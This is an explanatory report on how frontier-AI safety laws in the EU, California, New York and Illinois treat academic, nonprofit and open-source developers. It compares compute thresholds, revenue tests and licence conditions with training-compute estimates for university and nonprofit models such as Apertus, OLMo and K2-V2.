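# Exemptions for academic, nonprofit and open-source developers in catastrophic-risk AI rules

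## Frontier AI duties and the grounds for exemption

Several governments now place safety duties on whoever trains the largest general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and which other firms build products on. The European Union's AI Act has applied such duties since August 2025. California, New York and Illinois have followed. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature rewrote in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the first duties under Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) begin the same day. All four laws mainly target large companies, but universities, public research bodies, nonprofits and volunteer groups also train models without selling them, and some publish their models for anyone to download. The laws differ on whether these noncommercial developers must follow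 the same rules.

### What the rules require

A large developer under the state laws must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document describes how the developer judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it guards unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. No state prescribes a particular test. The developer sets out its own method of assessment, reviews the results when it decides on a release, and publishes a summary of them with the model. It must also report serious incidents to a state agency. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, gives 15 days for this; New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three states require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger. Illinois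 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first of its kind in any state. The EU's duties have much the same outline. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider of a top-tier model must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. ("Provider" is the Act's word for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market.)

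### Training compute as a legal measure

All four laws identify the models they cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as a systemic-risk model, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the classification rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The state laws set the threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order.

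The state laws count the computing power used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. They do not clearly cover people who adapt someone else's model. California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and a university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a small cluster has not done so. This reading matters because much academic work consists of such adaptation, but no court has yet had to rule on it.

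SB 53's criteria for reviewing its definitions suggest why it uses compute to determine which developers it covers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider how early a person can tell that the law will cover them, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer has to plan for it before training starts, whereas capabilities only become clear afterwards, through testing. Compute is harder to verify, since outsiders usually have to estimate it.

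Compute thresholds measure the effort that goes into training a model rather than its capabilities. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the EU Act, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. In case they are not, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must then consider the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output, as well as compute. It may also change the threshold, which it has placed under review. The state laws have no comparable provision. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's definition whatever its capabilities, and only the legislature can change that. An earlier draft of the California bill would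 have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but a committee analysis from the California State Assembly records that this power was replaced with yearly recommendations from the department.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;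 or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the scale of harm and the kind of incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these elements as alternatives, which would make the term much broader than it is in the statute. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, but that figure comes from the version before the 2026 rewrite.

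One exclusion that bears directly on open models covers risks arising from information that the public can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a general-purpose model). Textbooks and websites qualify, but another developer's model does not. Under this wording, a university could not defend a release by showing that a company's downloadable model already gives the same answers, which is the comparison many defenders of open release want to make.

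The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider and vaguer. The definition reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and harm to fundamental rights can be enough. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Taken literally, this means that a model in the category one year may fall out of it two years later because newer models have surpassed it, even though it has not become any safer.

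### Four grounds for escaping a duty

Both definitions concern what a model might do. The provisions that release developers from duties rest on other facts, which fall under four heads:

- The kind of institution. New York's law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).
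- The purpose of the model. The EU Act leaves out models that someone develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*).
- The manner of release. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence escapes two of the EU's documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model (European Commission's *Article 53*).
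- The size of the developer. In all three states a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of $500 million or less in the previous calendar year need not write a framework.

"Academic", "nonprofit", "open" and "small" describe different attributes, and a developer with one need not have the others. Suppose a university trains a frontier model and sells access to it through a website. The institution is academic, but research is not the model's sole purpose and nobody can download it. New York's exemption would protect the university's research but probably not its sales. The university may not be small either, because the revenue test covers the whole organisation and its affiliates, whatever they earn from AI. A university with a teaching hospital can pass $500 million without selling any AI services, although California's and New York's definitions do not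 say whether tuition, grants or donations count as "gross revenues".

A company with billions in revenue that publishes its weights under an open licence can seek an exemption only because of how it releases the model. A nonprofit with a modest income that keeps its model closed, perhaps because it thinks release would be unsafe, can seek one only because of its size. Its charitable status makes no difference in the EU, where a provider may be a public authority or any other body, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. So below the systemic-risk threshold, European law is easier on a nonprofit that publishes its model than on one that keeps it closed. That may be the right incentive for ordinary models, but it would be a strange one for dangerous models, and the Act does not extend it to them.

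### Exemptions, thresholds and lighter duties

An exemption excuses a developer whom the law would otherwise cover. A New York university that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for research has trained a frontier model as the RAISE Act defines it, but the act exempts the university. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A compute threshold determines whether the law covers a developer in the first place. A university whose largest model took 10^24 operations has not trained a frontier model under any of the three states' laws, so it needs no exemption.

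A compute threshold stops protecting a developer once its training run exceeds the limit, while an exemption may continue to apply. New York's exemption has no compute ceiling, so it would apply at 10^27 operations as well as at 10^26. The EU's open-source exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The EU's research provision is harder to classify. It formally limits the scope of the Act, so a pure research model falls outside the law altogether, but in effect it works as an exemption because the model's purpose removes the duties however much compute was used to train it.

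A frontier developer below the revenue line is still covered by the law but has fewer duties. With each new model, it must publish a short transparency report that gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It is exempt from the requirements for a framework, published risk assessments, regular summaries to the state about internal use and, in Illinois, an audit. Enforcement is also lighter, since New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers.

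How many developers get this lighter treatment depends on where legislators set the revenue threshold, which they can bargain over. California's bill began with a threshold of $100 million. The committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes the bill's authors made to address opponents' concerns.

### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights if anyone may download its trained parameters, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes code and data. "Open source" is a stricter label. To qualify for the EU's open-source exception, a model's licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions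 for GPAI models mean for you* explains that open-source providers keep their copyright duties because even an open-source model may reveal little about its training data.

The looser label matters more for catastrophic risk because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, and a licence clause will not stop somebody who is planning an attack. The state laws' definitions do not distinguish between open and closed models. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. On any natural reading, this includes posting the weights online, so an open release triggers the same transparency report as a paid service. However, the security practices in the framework cover only unreleased weights, so they no longer apply to weights that a developer has published.

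### Reasons for the grounds

The stated reasons for these grounds mostly have little to do with danger. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* bases the EU's research exclusion on freedom of science. Slaughter and May attribute the open-source exception to open models' contribution to research and growth, and to their usual transparency. The opening findings of SB 53 mention not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. These are decent reasons to spare developers some paperwork when their models are harmless, but they do not show which models are.

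Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* gives the EU's position that an open-source licence alone does not justify exempting a model that presents a systemic risk. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

An exemption could still be sound if its ground correlated with low danger. Perhaps universities train only modest models, or perhaps open release helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Evidence can bear on both claims. Can a regulator learn anything about how dangerous a model is from the type of institution that trained it, its purpose, how the developer released it or the developer's revenue?

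## How close universities and nonprofit projects come to the thresholds

The largest well-documented models from universities and nonprofits were trained with roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a tenth of the 10^26 at which the US state laws begin to apply. A slightly larger training run would take a few of these projects over the EU threshold, but none would yet need an exemption from the state laws. These figures are estimates, and a model's distance from either threshold depends partly on the estimation method.

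### Estimating training compute

The usual shortcut is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

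Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula estimates its training compute at 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), instead counts the operations in each part of the network, for a total of 6.74 × 10^24. Most of the 7% difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. The shortcut ignores this step because the number of operations it requires depends on passage length as well as model size. The main Apertus run used passages of 4,096 tokens, short enough that the omission hardly matters.

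By either count, Apertus is below the EU threshold and at about one-fifteenth of the state threshold. The figure covers only pretraining, whereas the state laws would also count any later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would have to increase the model's compute by half to reach even the EU threshold.

The Apertus team (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) makes the fairly narrow claim that it designed the model to comply with the AI Act's "data provisions". The team used only openly available web text and removed material from sites that had blocked AI crawlers, including from copies collected in earlier years. It also filtered out personal information and hid a small share of tokens during training to keep the model from memorizing passages word for word. These steps are not the risk assessment that the Act requires of systemic-risk models, and Apertus is too small to need one. The team did check by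 hand whether the model gave dangerous help with weapons, among other things, and found nothing that would have justified delaying the release.

CSCS paid for the project's computing in kind, with a grant of time on Alps, its supercomputer. NVIDIA made the chips.

### Other noncommercial models

BigScience, an international group of researchers, released BLOOM in 2022. It trained the model on NVIDIA chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with machine time from French public research bodies. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Apertus, but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens. Its training compute therefore comes to about 3.9 × 10^23 floating-point operations, one-seventeenth of Apertus's, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to whether a law covers a model.

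The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has trained a series of models called OLMo. *OLMo* (2024) acknowledges Harvard's Kempner Institute and a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and CSC, Finland's public computing centre, which gave the Allen Institute use of the LUMI supercomputer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, which went up to 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, or at most about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

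*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the successor model, reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision most developers train in. If every chip had run at that speed for all 56 days, the total would have been only 4.9 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate, the total is about 2 × 10^24. The institute puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

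The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded by the Emirati government in Abu Dhabi, has come closest to the EU threshold. According to *K2-V2* (2025), its 70-billion-parameter model K2-V2 was trained on 12.25 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 2.7 trillion in a second phase, all on NVIDIA H200 chips. The shortcut puts its training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as for Apertus.

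The shortcut leaves out much more here, though. The university trained K2-V2 on passages that lengthened from 8,192 tokens to as many as 524,288, and at that length attention takes far more computation than the rest of the model. Counting attention as the Apertus team did raises the estimate to as much as 8.3 × 10^24. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the university mixed shorter texts into the long-passage stages. Even so, a run 25% longer could have crossed the threshold on the detailed count while staying well below it on the shortcut. A developer this close to the threshold would need to know which method the regulator accepts.

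MBZUAI followed K2-V2 with a much larger model. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, describes six models released on 3 September 2026 with their weights, code and training data. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. The formula for compute takes the smaller number, because unused parameters require no arithmetic. K2 Horizon would therefore have reached 10^25 only after about 72 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Apertus was trained on. With 15 trillion tokens it would have used about 2.1 × 10^24, a third of K2-V2's compute. Using 375 billion in the formula with the same 15 trillion tokens would give 3.4 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model above the European threshold.

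| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| OLMo 2 (largest) | 2025 | 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | up to 1.2 × 10^24 | up to 12% |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | estimated from chip time | about 2 × 10^24 | about 20% |
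| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 to 8.3 × 10^24 | 63 to 83% |
| K2 Horizon (largest) | September 2026 | 23 billion active | 15 trillion assumed | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |

The MBZUAI models also fit the label "noncommercial" only loosely, and they don't come from the small, purely academic lab a legislator might picture. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes the K2 Horizon launch as part of the UAE's effort to become a global AI hub. The university gives the weights away, but companies including Amazon's cloud service and the chipmaker Cerebras offer access to the models. Cerebras and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had already joined the university in launching a reasoning model built on K2-V2, according to WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026).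 In October, the university and another company launched a family of Arabic models, according to WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026).

### What public supercomputers could do

Past models show what noncommercial developers have chosen to train, or could afford to, but the machines they use could support larger training runs. The time a machine would need to reach a threshold is the number of operations required divided by the machine's effective speed. That speed is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and by utilisation (the share of that peak that goes into useful training).

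Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, as *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) confirms. Each has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine performs 10,752 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4, or about 4.3 × 10^18 operations a second. It would need 27 days to reach 10^25 operations and 272 days to reach 10^26.

The Apertus run was slower than that. At its best, it processed 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips, about 33% of peak. Using the whole of Alps would probably lower that speed, because chips lose more time to coordination as their number grows. At 4,096 chips, efficiency had already fallen to about 80% of what a small group of chips achieves. Failures and restarts added further delays. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days once everything was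 in place, though the computation alone would take 59.

| Machine and assumption | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, all chips at 40% of peak | 27 | 272 |
| Alps, all chips at Apertus's best speed | 33 | 331 |
| Alps, 4,096 chips, with overheads as for Apertus | 134 | 1,335 |
| JUPITER, about 24,000 chips at 40% of peak | 12 | 122 |
| Aurora, all tiles at 100 trillion operations a second | 9 | 91 |

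JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, uses the same type of chip as Alps but has more than twice as many. Aurora, at the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, uses Intel hardware with 127,488 "tiles" (half-processors that software treats as separate chips). Its speed per tile in the table is an assumption, set at less than a third of the speed each Alps chip achieved.

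Evidence from Aurora itself is more modest. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model on 12,288 tiles with only about 10% less efficiency than on 384. That is a good result, but they used less than a tenth of the machine and stopped after 100 billion tokens. With 10 billion parameters active at a time, training took about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the EU threshold. The work shows that Aurora can train such a model quickly, but not that a project would get enough time on the machine to finish one.

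Universities without a national supercomputer are much further from the thresholds. Reaching 10^26 operations in a year takes about 8,000 H100-class chips running continuously at 40% of peak speed. Empire AI, the New York computing consortium that benefits from the state's exemption, started in 2024 with about a hundred. With that many chips, reaching even the EU threshold would take about eight years.

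### Ability and allocation

The largest public machines could train a model above 10^25 in weeks and one above 10^26 in months. The main obstacle is that they are shared with other users. Alps also serves climate and weather forecasting and traditional scientific simulation. Coles and colleagues describe how the centre moved processors between these uses by hand, and temporarily gave Apertus more of them so that the team could meet its release deadline. Apertus never had more than 38% of the chips.

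The project still interfered with other users' work. Preparing the training text slowed the shared storage. When the team checked which websites refused AI crawlers, the traffic looked so much like an attack that internet providers raised alarms, and the centre risked having its addresses blocklisted, which would have cut off unrelated projects. Other users' jobs also slowed the training. CSCS needed its suppliers' help to deal with faults in the network software that had not shown up at smaller scale.

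The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, and Alps can supply about 94 million in a year. At the same efficiency, a model at the EU threshold would take about 9 million, just under a tenth of Alps's annual capacity. A determined government could grant that much, and Switzerland has already granted two-thirds of it. A model at 10^26 would take about 89 million chip-hours, close to 95% of annual capacity, with no allowance for maintenance. An allocation committee could not approve that without closing Alps to nearly everyone else, so a run of this size would require a political decision and probably a new machine.

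A noncommercial developer can also rent chips. At the Allen Institute's price of $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and for 10^26 about $140 million, excluding staff, data, failed experiments and later tuning. A large foundation or a research ministry could afford the first sum. The second would be a very large grant for a single model, though perhaps not for a state that sees AI as important to its national standing. Money is therefore a weaker barrier than the chip counts suggest, and a rich enough sponsor could remove it without warning to legislators.

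Volunteers with home computers are still far below the thresholds. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026), unrelated to the legal archive of the same name, describes a training run that anyone could join over the internet. The 330 participating machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, took 40 days to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. That is about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the EU threshold of 10^25. At the same rate, the group would need 42 years to reach the threshold. If such a project grew large enough, regulators would have difficulty deciding who the developer was, since no participant holds the whole model.

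### How many models will cross

Companies are already well past both thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. After California passed SB 53 that September, Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted three models that met its thresholds. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still described the number as "only a handful" and cited unnamed analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

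Kumar and Manning assume that the computing power devoted to AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide that amount among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148).

These are counts of models, and one company may train several. They include models that nobody will offer in Europe or the United States, and they do not separate universities from companies. The underlying database, from the research group Epoch AI, lists only notable models, so it is likely to miss some smaller ones. Export limits, a fall in investment or a change in how developers split their spending between training and use would all make the forecast inaccurate, though the direction of the trend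 is less doubtful than the totals.

The same data indicate the gap between academic and industrial computing. In 2023, about 90% of the training compute in the database went into models within a factor of ten of the largest one. Apertus, released two years later, was at least fifteen times smaller than the largest commercial models of its year, so it would have fallen outside that range. The hardware gap is similar. Apertus used at most 4,096 chips, while Coles and colleagues note that companies and governments have announced data centres with 100,000.

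It is hard to tell whether noncommercial projects are catching up. Training compute grew seventeenfold in the roughly three years from BLOOM to Apertus, or about two and a half times a year. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year for leading models, so on these figures the gap is widening. Even at the slower rate, though, a public project would reach 10^26 in about 2028. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and K2 Horizon, which has more parameters but took less compute to train, may be a sign that universities will focus on efficiency instead.

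A university or nonprofit that crosses a threshold does not have to be American to have duties under the state laws. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use. That would include the two institutions that have come closest, which are in Zurich and Abu Dhabi. New York's exemption would not help them because it covers only universities in the state.

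A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models will fall within a factor of ten of that run each year through 2028. Under a relative threshold, a public project that grew more slowly than the leading companies would remain outside the law without needing an exemption. A fixed threshold reaches developers further and further behind the frontier as chips improve and rental prices fall.

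## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and why it stops at systemic risk

A developer that publishes a model under an open licence can be exempt from three of the EU's duties, all of which concern paperwork and contacts for regulators or business customers. The exemption applies only while the model stays out of the systemic-risk class, which for most developers means using fewer than 10^25 operations in training. Apertus and K2-V2, the university models that have come closest to that figure, are therefore near the point where an open licence would no longer exempt their developers from these duties.

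### The duties an open licence removes

The Act's duties begin well below 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model above that threshold does not count because it performs only one task. The Commission settled on 10^23 after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included smaller models, but it decided these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The threshold leaves out much small-scale academic work but none of the large projects. Even BLOOM, from 2022, took almost four times 10^23 operations to train.

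The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on the interpretation in the guidelines, so a developer who departs from it risks enforcement.

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, which the European Commission sets out in its consolidated text of July 2026. The provider must:

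- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over if the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit) asks for it;
- give information on the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
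- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 adds a fifth duty for providers outside the EU, who must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

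Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts their developers from appointing a representative in the EU. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption from appointing a representative may be the most useful of the three for noncommercial developers, because the recent large projects come from outside the EU, in Switzerland, the United States and Abu Dhabi. Each would otherwise need to find someone in the EU willing to vouch for its compliance.

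| Duty | Closed model below systemic risk | Open-source model below systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
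| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A developer that publishes its whole training set, as MBZUAI did with K2 Horizon, gets no further relief for doing so. It must still fill in the template, although that should be easy when the data are already public.

The Act has a separate open-source provision for AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) concludes that this provision offers little protection to researchers who post models on the code-sharing site GitHub, because it excludes high-risk systems and because many GitHub projects have no proper open-source licence.

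### What counts as free and open source

A provider loses the exemption if its licence withholds any of the four required rights: access, use, modification and redistribution. According to the European Commission, disqualifying terms include a ban on redistribution, a requirement to get a separate licence for particular commercial uses or once a product passes a certain number of monthly users, and a restriction to noncommercial or research use.

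The last of these has an odd result for universities. A university that wants scientists to study its model, but does not want companies to profit from it, might choose a research-only licence. It must then write the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model even though the licence forbids them to do so, and appoint a representative if it is outside the EU. A company that gives its model away under a permissive licence, perhaps to attract customers to its cloud service, has none of these duties. The exemption depends on how much the licence allows other people to do, not on the developer's motives. Under other provisions, a university with a restrictive licence might still avoid the Act altogether if its release is not a commercial activity or serves only research.

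The Commission's guidelines allow developers worried about misuse to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the licence terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the guidelines, which allows only restrictions that ensure attribution or keep later versions under similar terms. BLOOM's licence, for example, lists forbidden uses, and it is unclear whether every restriction on such a list would be allowed.

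A provider may also verify who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. However, the licence must let each recipient pass the model on, so the provider can only check people who download it directly from the provider.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, which must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and any instructions or tools needed to integrate it into a product. Training data and code are not on the list, so projects like Olmo publish much more than the exemption requires.

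### What counts as making money from the model

The third condition is that the provider does not monetise the model, and the Commission reads this broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it:

- lets academics use the model free but charges businesses;
- requires users to buy support or training before they can use the model;
- offers the model only on its own website, where users must pay or see advertisements;
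- makes users hand over personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security.

A developer can sell optional services, including a premium version with extra features, as long as the model itself remains free and usable without them. A university could therefore post its weights for anyone to download and also sell access to a hosted copy. MBZUAI's arrangement with the companies that host its models seems safe on this reading, because nobody has to use those companies to get the models.

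Many smaller publishers probably do not meet these conditions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines how people who post models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, refer to the Act. Few report on compliance, and the study suggests that some may be relying on the open-source exemption. That explanation is a guess, because the study did not establish how many publishers wrongly believe they qualify. The study also cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the page where a developer normally describes what a model does and how to use it. A publisher without one will struggle to show that it has made the required information public.

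### How the compromise came about

The European Parliament started from a stricter position on open models. Its negotiating text, endorsed on 14 June 2023 according to europeansources.info, exempted most open-source AI components but expressly excluded "foundation models", the term then used for large general-purpose models. Providers of these models would have had to assess risks and document their work whatever licence they chose.

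In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other groups that support open development responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to make the requirements for foundation models proportionate, take account of how open projects work, and make clear that posting a component in a public repository would not by itself bring its developer under the Act.

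Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The compromise split general-purpose models into two classes and gave open-source providers relief only in the lower-risk class. An earlier text of the exemption, preserved in Algolia's *Article 52c*, already required open-source providers to have a copyright policy and a training summary. It used the phrase "free and open licence" instead of the final Act's "free and open-source licence". Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 21 May.

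Compared with Parliament's position, the open-source groups did well for ordinary models but gained much less for the most advanced ones. The recitals explain the difference mainly by transparency. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, an open-source model is already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. On that view, it makes sense to lift duties meant to inform people.

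The same reasoning cannot excuse a provider from testing a model for dangerous capabilities, since publishing the weights does not test for them. This is consistent with Recital 104 of the Act, under which openness alone does not exempt a systemic-risk model. The recital is less convincing on why the two documentation duties should also apply again. The AI Office can clearly use technical documentation to check a provider's safety work, but it is harder to see what companies building on the model gain from a second set of information when the first is already public.

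### Crossing into systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the total will exceed 10^25. A university using a public supercomputer would often know early, because the computing centre has to reserve the chip-hours. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total through training and any later fine-tuning.

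The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, provided they record their assumptions. That tolerance is wide for a model as close to the threshold as K2-V2. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still be within the permitted error.

The provider's total must include the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even for samples it discarded. It may leave out the computing used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, safety testing and failed experiments. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A university could therefore distil a strong model into a fairly capable one while remaining far below 10^25.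 The Commission could still designate the smaller model as a systemic-risk model, but the university would not automatically have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute.

### Contesting the presumption

The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest when it notifies. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models. A provider would support this with benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and with details such as the model's size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof and must produce enough evidence to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

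A public project just over the threshold might have a good case. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. If a successor to Apertus were trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, when leading companies will have used more than ten times as much, its developers could probably show that it was well behind the frontier. They could make the same argument whether or not they published the weights, since neither an open licence nor nonprofit status counts as a reason.

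The duties apply from the time the model meets the criterion, and contesting the presumption does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Preparing the case may be the greatest burden for a small team, particularly if the team has to do the safety work at the same time.

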